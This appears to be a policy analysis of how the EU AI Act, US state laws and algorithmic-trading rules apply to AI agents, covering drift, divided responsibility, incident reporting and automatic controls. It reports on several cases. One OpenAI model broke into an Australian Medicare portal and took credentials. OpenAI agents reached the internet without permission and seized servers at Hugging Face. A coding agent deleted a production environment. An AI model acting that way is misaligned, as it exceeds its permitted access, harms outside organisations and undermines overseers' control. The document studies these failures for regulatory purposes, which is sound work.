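The evening-school case depends on what the provider must determine in advance. If stating that the agent has a memory is enough, the allowance covers almost anything the agent might learn, including a manager's prejudice. But no agent with a useful memory could qualify for it if the provider must list every note in advance.

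The wording supports a position between these two. Article 43(4) refers to changes to the system "and its performance", so the provider has to describe the mechanism and set limits on the results. The vendor could document that memory affects the style of emails and the timing of interviews but never the scoring request, and that invitation rates for a fixed set of test CVs must stay within a stated range. The vendor would then know that a note about evening schools falls outside the plan if it reaches the screening agent.

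It is also unclear who is responsible when an agent finds new tools itself. Article 25 transfers a provider's duties to a person or organisation that modifies a system, and an agent is neither. If the recruitment agent finds a background-check service and starts using it, the vendor seems responsible for the change because it allowed the agent to add tools. The vendor might reply that the employer's instructions prompted the search. Limiting the agent to a fixed list of tools, assessed before sale, would avoid this dispute.

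### Drift that nobody can trace

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. An agent drifts when its behaviour changes during use without anyone releasing a new version. In their view, the difficulty is where to draw the line between adaptation the provider anticipated and a substantial modification.

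The Act's text supports this argument. A provider that cannot tell what changed cannot tell whether it had planned the change, so it does not know whether it needs a new assessment. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle", which the provider would struggle to show. The provider must be able to demonstrate compliance to the authorities, so not knowing what changed does not excuse it.

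However, the argument depends mostly on the drift being "untraceable". An agent's memory often consists of text or database entries stored outside the model. The vendor can keep dated copies and log which entries the agent read before each action. If scores shift, the vendor can rerun last month's CVs with last month's memory and see whether the difference disappears. This drift may be easier to trace than drift in a model that retrains itself, because retraining spreads the change across a vast number of numerical weights.

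Reruns have limits because language models can give different answers to the same input, so the vendor must repeat each run and compare averages. The screening company may also have retired the old model. Even so, the finding works better as a design requirement than as a bar on adaptive agents. A provider that wants memory in a high-risk agent must keep that memory open to inspection and save earlier versions.

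How much tracing is enough remains unsettled. A weekly run on 500 fixed CVs would show that behaviour had changed, but might not show why. That could satisfy Article 72, which covers continuing compliance, without establishing whether the provider planned the change, as Article 43(4) requires. Technical standards should help. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on providers' quality management. The rest are still in development.

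The high-risk rules may not apply to some agents for years. According to the draft guidelines, systems on the market before a cut-off date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer's agent whose code stayed fixed while its memory grew could remain outside the rules unless an authority treated the accumulated memory as a change in design.

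### Bounded artefacts and many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues attribute difficulties like these to how the Act is built. They first argue that what they call artefact-centric regulation, meaning rules built around discrete models or systems, will probably fail to address risks that arise once agents are in use. Legislators modelled the Act's conformity assessment on EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer tests a product and then sells it. Much of the recruitment agent's risk comes from the tools it can access and the agents it calls on, and both can change after the sale.

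They also describe a "many hands" problem. Model developers tend to have the most technical expertise, while system providers and deployers know more about the setting. The Act tries to bridge this gap by requiring providers to disclose information down the supply chain. Disclosure does little about a risk that appears only when the parts are combined, because no company has the relevant information to disclose. The model developer cannot fully anticipate what its model will do inside a particular agent with particular tools. After the six-point drop in scores, all three suppliers could truthfully report that their own part had met its specification.

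Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge one advantage of dividing responsibility. Some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are easier to fix once in the model than separately in every agent built on it. They object to making a party responsible for what it has no practical control over, and they cite software suppliers in the United States passing risk to end users.

The Commission's draft guidelines partly answer the artefact argument. They treat components that share a high-risk purpose as one system, even if the components come as separate products. In the recruitment example, the vendor chose the screening agent, connected it and sold the result, so the vendor is the obvious provider of the whole system. Its risk management under Article 9 should then cover the pair, including the combined effect of a scoring error and a cut-off. The single-system assumption works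 reasonably well for agents that one company has assembled, because the "system" can include all of them.

The many-hands argument is harder to answer with these guidelines, because they cover only whether a system is high-risk, not who the provider of a combined system is. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle that question.

### Agents under separate control

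The one-system rule depends on someone having intended the combination. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider specifies, and under the draft guidelines, the provider assesses that purpose before the system goes on the market. If the recruitment agent instead searches an online directory each morning and picks the cheapest screening agent available, the pair may change daily, and nobody chose it before the recruitment agent went on the market.

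The one-system rule can probably cover this case. A vendor that lets its agent hire screening agents intends the whole arrangement to evaluate candidates, even if it doesn't know in advance which ones its agent will hire. The vendor could test a sample of screening agents and restrict its agent to an approved list. Under the alternative reading, vendors would benefit from leaving the choice to the agent.

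The rule fails when the agents serve opposing interests. According to the draft guidelines, the high-risk recruitment category doesn't cover an AI system that helps candidates tailor their CVs to a job, because the candidate controls it. Thousands of applicants might use such agents, which might learn which phrases the employer's screening agent rewards. Scores would then partly depend on which agent an applicant used, and people who wrote their own CVs would be at a disadvantage. The applicants' agents and the employer's agent have no common purpose, so they don't form one system, and no company counts as the provider for their interactions.

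The screening company can still act on Articles 15 and 72 by testing its agent on CVs written by popular assistants and watching for scores that bunch near the top. But it sees only the documents and cannot find out how another company's agent produced them. It also has no duty to examine what happens across the labour market if dozens of employers' agents react to the same tactic. If the applicant's agent has a provider, the high-risk duties, including monitoring under Article 72, do not apply to that provider.

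The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were originally due by 2 February 2026 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*), but the Commission published them on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. The Commission's service desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, describes them as a draft awaiting formal adoption, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that adoption was scheduled for the end of 2026. Agents may get more specific attention later. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents on 16 November as a possible subject for future advice.

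The guidelines on transparency are further along. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that they were published on 20 July, shortly before the duties in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August. That article requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The recruitment agent must therefore let an applicant it chats with know that it is an AI. The duty is owed to people, so it does not require the screening agent to identify itself to the recruitment agent.

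### What the code of practice asks of model developers

The voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing the problem of interacting agents. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, whose failures could affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is designated as posing systemic risk.

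Developers who follow the chapter must look for systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable before releasing the model. The sources of risk they consider include collusion and failures of coordination with other AI systems, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe. Developers must also evaluate the model in realistic conditions, for example as part of an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over time, and not only test its answers to single questions. Measure 5.1 of the code gives examples of safeguards, including techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents, such as ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. A developer can follow the code without adopting any of these examples.

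As worded, the Act lets developers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard the EU has formally recognised, but only the standard creates a presumption of conformity with the Act. The European Parliament's briefing also limits the presumption to harmonised standards, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues write that complying with the code creates it. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models.

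The code also covers only part of the recruitment problem. Developers must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also identify other risks that could spread widely through the market. A scoring error that denies a hundred people an interview is unlikely to count as one of these unless many employers share it. A developer could test carefully for collusion between agents and still not know that one vendor rejects everyone who scores 69.

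## Incident reporting: deadlines in days, actions in seconds

When an AI system causes serious harm, the EU AI Act and newer laws in California and New York require the company behind it to tell a public authority within 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the law and the harm. Agents can do damage much faster than that. But in the two best-documented cases of 2026, weeks passed before the developer understood what its agents had done, and a reporting deadline would not have started until then.

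### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model it did not intend to release how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal between about 4am and 5am on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

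The government then added further delays. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

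OpenAI's models had also accessed the websites of three other Australian public bodies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company told one on 10 September, another on the 18th and the last on the 24th. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

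The first notice was inaccurate despite the wait. OpenAI told Services Australia by email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The company's later statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Even an incomplete warning in mid-August would have let the agency close the security hole four weeks earlier.

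### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while trying to complete tests of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a talk by OpenAI to date the agents' first unauthorised route to the internet to 26 May. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that an OpenAI team noticed agents going online without permission at around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the agents but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

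On 4 July the agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. The company revoked the credentials the agents had taken and fixed the flaw they had used, but four days later the agents found another way to communicate with one another. At Hugging Face, they went from initial access to administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company about the attack that day, unaware that its own agents were responsible. It found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

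Nobody could have reviewed the agents' actions one by one during those 13 hours. But OpenAI's staff had received a warning on 27 June, more than a week before the agents found their new way to communicate. They had time to act on it but misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Kiro

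Amazon disputes that its outage was an AI incident. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite it as an example of an agent malfunctioning, because the coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment in December 2025. In a February 2026 reply to a Financial Times story, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, and argued that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Amazon also said the interruption affected only the service customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, which is a much smaller event than the phrase "regional outage" suggests.

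Both accounts can be true, since the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent carried it out. The disagreement still matters for reporting, because a company that classifies an event as "access control" may never ask whether it has an AI incident to report. The interruption lasted 13 hours, but little else about the timeline is public.

### Would anyone have had to report?

The table lists the main deadlines. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets the reporting duty for high-risk systems. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The code of practice is voluntary and covers developers of general-purpose models.

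| Rule | What starts the clock | Limit | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The European Commission's AI Office |
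| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour limit, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer determines that an incident occurred, as the governor described it on signing | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

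Article 73 would not have covered any of the three incidents. It applies to high-risk systems on the EU market, and neither a coding agent nor an unreleased research model is normally one. The incident must also have led to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI found no evidence that its model had read anyone's medical records.

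SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to OpenAI, but it defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents arguably came close to this. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the intrusion, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law since the incident, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

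New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but it would probably not have helped. The state amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, and the deadline doesn't apply to an incident that falls outside the definition.

The European code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest to covering the Hugging Face case. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, as reportable even if no one is hurt, and its reporting commitment covers a model's whole life cycle. A five-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July. The main doubt is whether the commitment applies to an incident driven mostly by an internal model that OpenAI had not placed on the EU market.

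### The weeks before discovery

All these deadlines run from when the company learns of a problem. If they had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August and a 72-hour limit on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent its email. Either deadline would have helped, but 54 of the 83 days before the email had already passed by 12 August.

Deadlines that start at discovery also give developers a reason not to search their old logs. OpenAI searched its logs after the Hugging Face incident, though these deadlines didn't require it to. Starting the clock when the agent acts would be unworkable, because a company can't report what it doesn't yet know. A duty to monitor agents while they run, and to review their logs within a fixed period, would address the delay more directly. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and restricted its research models'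 network access, which should do more to prevent another 54-day delay than any reporting deadline.

None of the rules in the table requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered. A developer could have fully complied with California's rule by reporting to the state's emergency office within 15 days, while Services Australia continued to run a portal with a security flaw.

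### A causal link to one system

Article 73 sets an outer limit of 15 days for reporting a serious incident, but the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Nugteren objects in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the rule depends on someone being able to attribute an incident to a specific system and provider. Harm from an interaction between agents may have no single source.

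The Act's wording is broader than that objection suggests, because a system can be one cause among several. A serious incident is one to which a system leads "directly or indirectly", and the provider needs to establish only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage, a misconfigured permission, would not by itself remove a similar incident from Article 73 if the agent were high-risk, since the agent's action can also be a cause.

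The harder problem is that the reporting deadline starts only once a supplier is aware of the incident. In the recruitment example, the lower scores for applicants with career breaks could be a serious incident if they amounted to unlawful discrimination. But neither supplier's own checks revealed the problem, so neither supplier's deadline would have started.

Finding the cause of a failure can be hard even with complete records. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive error, and the researchers tested whether language models could identify the same agent and step. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Nugteren reports that the experts also found the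 task difficult, needing over 30 hours and several rounds of discussion and marking 15–30% of cases as uncertain.

Later methods do better. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West and colleagues (2025) had a model work through what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. This method found the decisive step in 47.5% of the automatically generated cases in the same data and 29.3% of the more complex, hand-built ones. Both studies used 2025 models, so they are weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 can do.

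In a more recent investigation, Hugging Face used its own AI systems to reconstruct over 17,000 actions by the attackers in hours instead of days, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026). Even so, OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it. Better log analysis mainly helps investigators work out what an agent did. Finding out whose agent it was is a separate problem, and US standards bodies are working on verifiable identifiers for agents that are meant to help with it.

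A company also doesn't need to find the exact step before it reports, because Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report followed by a full one. Low accuracy in identifying the step is therefore a poor excuse for a late report, though it does make the cause harder to fix.

### Reports that go to different places

Nugteren also points out that the Act divides reports between authorities. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. If an agent harms job applicants partly because of a flaw in its model and partly because of how the vendor connected it, each authority receives only part of the explanation. When several providers' systems are involved, each provider can report only what appears in its own logs.

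The Act partly fixes this by requiring national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so someone there could connect the reports. But the Act does not require the companies to investigate jointly, and two accurate reports may not appear to describe the same event. OpenAI had been dealing with one half of the Hugging Face incident internally for weeks before it recognised the other.

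To fill this gap, Nugteren proposes that the Commission and the AI Office develop guidance on joint investigations, including when companies must cooperate and what they should share. Researchers, civil society groups and users could also submit evidence of suspected incidents, which the draft guidelines on Article 73 do not provide for. An organisation that advises job applicants might notice before any supplier that people with career breaks had stopped getting interviews.

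### Stopping harm and learning from it

Reporting serves two purposes, and slow deadlines affect them differently. The first is to stop harm. The recruitment agent in the earlier example takes 6,000 actions an hour, so it would take 432,000 in 72 hours and more than two million in 15 days. An authority that waits for a report will be too late to stop even the first day's actions. Stopping harm that early depends on stop controls, including automatic halts like those used in financial trading, and on the duty in Article 26 to suspend a system that may present a risk.

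However, harm can continue after an agent has finished. The Medicare agent got what it could in June, but the vulnerability it found was still there in September, when Services Australia confirmed it. Anyone else who discovered it could have used it in the meantime. Stolen credentials also stay dangerous until somebody cancels them. A warning within a day or two can prevent this later harm, but a 15-day deadline is too long.

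The other purpose of reporting is learning, which often takes longer. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, more than five weeks after it recognised its role. According to Sabin, the report revealed that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when their proper tools failed. OpenAI could hardly have established that within 72 hours. The public disclosures in July also prompted the review that uncovered the Medicare breach. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

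A 15-day deadline is usually short enough for learning from incidents. Narrow definitions of a reportable incident are a bigger problem, because incidents that fall outside them come to light only if the company discloses them or an authority already knows what to ask for. Alabama's attorney general, for example, sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident in August. Even 15 days can be too long if a developer keeps training models in the meantime and rewarding the behaviour that caused the incident.

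Cybersecurity law already separates the two purposes. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, an organisation in a covered sector must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. The first message can be short and uncertain because the later ones correct it. But NIS2 puts the duty on the affected organisation, and Services Australia didn't know that anything had happened. For agents, the developer would also need a duty to warn the affected organisation directly.

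Australia may be among the first to decide on such a rule. OpenAI has promised to fund a taskforce of outside experts, and Stanciuc reports that it is due to propose better reporting rules before the end of 2026. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Recipients would also need to read warnings quickly, and OpenAI's email went to an inbox that Services Australia checked once a day.

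## Algorithmic trading: rules already written for machine speed

More than a decade ago, trading programs were already sending orders to stock exchanges faster than anyone could read them, and programs from different firms were reacting to one another. The rules that financial regulators wrote in response do not rely on the human-pace assumption, and they partly drop the single-system assumption. Those programs were much simpler than today's AI agents, but most of the rules limit what a program can do to the market, however it reaches its decisions.

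### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US markets fell more than 5% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), explained the crash in joint findings that September, collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. At 2:32pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures, contracts worth about $4.1 billion in total whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company had set its selling program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

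High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts and then sold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, their programs traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program sold in proportion to trading volume, so it sold faster as volume rose.

This was an interaction risk. The fund's program followed its instructions, and the high-speed programs kept their holdings small, as their owners intended. CME Group, which owns the exchange, reviewed an hour of trading that contained more than 3 million messages and told regulators it had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity.

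At 2:45:28pm, an automatic control on the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, without anyone having to notice the fall and decide to act. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The contract reopened at 1056.75 and rose to 1097 in the next three minutes.

The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and the exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values moments earlier. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes an early hypothesis that the New York Stock Exchange made the fall worse by slowing its own trading while other exchanges carried on. The final findings did not treat this as a dominant cause, but it shows why it is difficult to pause one part of a connected market.

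### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its software. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

A technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the software switch that had once turned it on. When customers' orders arrived, the eighth server ran the old function, which split each order into smaller ones and sent them to market. The function could no longer count how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, it produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

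Knight's staff were supervising the system, but their tools were inadequate. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 automated emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. When the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings build up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function on those servers too.

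The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these positions had grown at an even pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

### Blocking an order before it reaches the market

Knight had broken a rule already in force. In 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger of a slow reaction with a hypothetical faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. A two-minute delay in spotting the problem would let through 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

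The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), therefore requires checks before an order enters the market. The broker must set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for itself as a whole. Its controls must be reasonably designed to reject any order that would exceed those limits. They must also reject orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The test for errors covers single orders and orders over a short period, so a stream of individually normal orders can still be blocked.

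The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", which ended the practice of letting customers send orders with no checks by the broker. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff allow a broker to use another company's tools, including an exchange's, if the broker alone controls them and does not rely only on the supplier's assurances. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

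### What EU rules ask of each trading firm

The EU's requirements for firms are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to test a trading program away from the live market before the program goes live, and to get authorisation for its use from a person chosen by senior management. The firm must also limit the number and value of orders and the number of markets the program may enter. Each year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

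The only programs the regulation exempts from testing are those that decide what to trade but leave a person to carry out the order. EU lawmakers thus distinguished between advising and acting years before the same question arose with AI agents.

Once the program is trading, automatic controls block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume, and cap the number of messages. Another control, which would have suited Knight's old function, counts how often a strategy has run and disables the system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated staff member turns it back on.

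People can override a block only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk-management team must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it. These rare overrides are very different from the frequent approvals that worked poorly in Anthropic's test with programmers.

The firm must also have both the trader in charge and an independent risk team monitor trading in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and the response must follow "as soon as possible". At Knight's average rate, about 7,400 trades would have gone through in those five seconds, so a fast alert is useful only if automatic blocks have already contained the damage.

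Finally, each firm needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm must know which program and which trader or client sent each order. The firm must also be able to shut the program down without disrupting the market, which is a firmer requirement than the AI Act's qualified duty to provide a stop button. A kill function cannot undo completed trades, so if Knight had cancelled its outstanding orders after ten minutes, it would still have owned what it had already bought.

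### What only the venue can do

A trading venue, such as a stock exchange, sees orders from all its members, whereas each firm sees its own orders and those of its clients. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) therefore gives venues separate duties. Its article on preventing disorderly trading, reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation, requires a venue to limit the number of orders each member sends per second and to be able to suspend a member on its own initiative. The UK has kept a version of this article, and the FCA's text of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* also requires a policy on cancelling orders and transactions.

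| Stage | The trading firm | The venue |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | Tests its programs and sets limits for them | Checks prospective members and sets conditions for their controls |
| During trading | Monitors its own and its clients' orders | Caps each member's order rate and manages sharp price movements |
| In an emergency | Cancels its own outstanding orders | Cancels a member's outstanding orders in set circumstances or suspends its access |
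| After a bad trade | Checks its records and adjusts or stops the program | Can cancel trades under its published policy |

A trading venue's members must declare that they have tested their programs against disorderly conditions, but the venue has no duty to judge whether those tests were adequate. The venue's own controls are a backup in case a member's controls fail.

Some trading halts apply to everyone. After the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges to introduce pauses in the trading of individual US shares. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes a later version, in which the exchanges set a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls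 7%, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day.

Futures exchanges have their own limits and coordinate some of them with the share markets. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes a two-minute pause in US share-index futures if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour overnight. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025) reports that in 2024 the EU's securities regulator proposed rewriting the venue rules to cover a new mandate on circuit breakers.

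### Have the controls worked?

The best evidence for automatic halts is still the five-second pause in 2010, because prices began to recover as soon as it ended. But it is a single case, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two regulators concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short after important news. A pause can give buyers time to return when programs have driven prices away from what people think shares are worth, but it can't do much when investors have good reason to sell.

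Market-wide halts had a larger trial in March 2020, when the pandemic triggered them four times. A report on those halts, filed with the SEC, sets out yearly tests in which firms confirm that they can receive the halt message and then resume trading, or that they have tried to. The tests are needed because a halt works only if every connected firm's systems respond properly.

The evidence on firms' own limits is less encouraging. Knight's failure came about a year after the market access rule began to apply, and its compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking which ones were missing. In the October before the failure, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault but did not review its controls more broadly.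 The SEC (2013) settled the case over the August failure for $12 million, its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was far larger than the fine and pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported.

FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, has continued to find similar weaknesses at other firms. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that set unreasonable capital limits or relied on suppliers' tools without understanding how they worked. FINRA's *Market Access* reports that some firms had no pre-trade limits for certain venues, especially when trading bonds. These findings don't show how common the faults are. Blocked orders rarely make the news, so there is also no count of the accidents that the controls have prevented.

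Halts can also cause problems. In December 2018, CME Group paused falling share-index futures several times for ten seconds each. CME said in a statement, carried in investingLive's *Statement from the Chicago mercantile Exchnage on the ES drop*, that the pauses prevented even sharper moves. But the exchange rejected some types of order during the pauses, which disrupted programs that were trading in small slices. Finance Magnates' *CME Breaks Down Again* describes a two-minute halt at the close of natural gas trading in January 2026 that distorted the day's official closing price. An exchange that can halt trading for everyone is also a single point of failure. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre stopped CME's futures and options trading for several hours.

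### Which controls suit an AI agent

The most useful idea to borrow is a limit outside the program that blocks an action before it takes effect. The retailer in the earlier example could cap each refund and the total its agent pays out in an hour. It could also pause the agent after 20 refunds on the same product until an employee has reviewed them. The payment service would have to enforce these limits. A spending limit that appears only in the agent's instructions is like Knight's $2 million limit, because nothing outside the system enforces it.

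Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it. AI agents need something similar when they pass work to other agents. If a shopper authorises her agent to spend $300 and it divides the job among three others, software should check their combined spending against that limit. Checking each agent separately against the $300 would let the three spend $900. EU trading rules cover a related case, in which a broker's client passes its market access on to its own clients. The broker must be able to tell these clients' order flows apart, although it need not know who the clients are.

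Other controls need little adaptation. A company can release an agent with tight limits and loosen them later, test it at twice its normal load, and record which agent took each action so it can stop the right one.

Trading controls have a large advantage, though, because there are few kinds of order, and each one names a security, a price and a quantity that a computer can compare with the current market. A job rejection has no market price to check it against. A cap of 100 rejections an hour would catch a recruitment agent that suddenly rejected everyone, but it would miss the scoring error described earlier, which caused no burst of activity. Trading limits have the same weakness to a lesser degree. A price limit can't identify an unwanted order at an ordinary price, so Knight also needed a limit on its total holdings. For agents that make errors of judgement, a company still needs to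 test outcomes and have people review them.

Pre-trade checks also work because an order has to pass through a known connection to reach the exchange. An agent with a web browser may have many routes to the same result. The OpenAI model that broke into the Medicare portal used a route that no one had given it. A company must therefore restrict the agent's network access and permissions first, or the agent may bypass the checks.

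### Who could act as the venue?

Sometimes the business at which agents converge can do the job itself, without a new institution, if it expects agents as customers. In the mispriced TV example, the store sees every refund request, even though it controls none of the agents that sent them. It could reject any price match more than 50% below the TV's average price that week, much as an exchange rejects an order at an absurd price. It could also pause refunds on any product that suddenly gets many more requests, to give an employee time to correct the listing.

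This does not work when the effects are spread across many businesses. When applicants' agents tailor CVs for dozens of employers, each employer sees only its own applications. A model developer may see much of what its own model does, but not what agents built on a rival's model do. A payment network sees payments but not emails or job rejections. Like a single exchange in 2010, each can slow its own part of the market while the rest continues.

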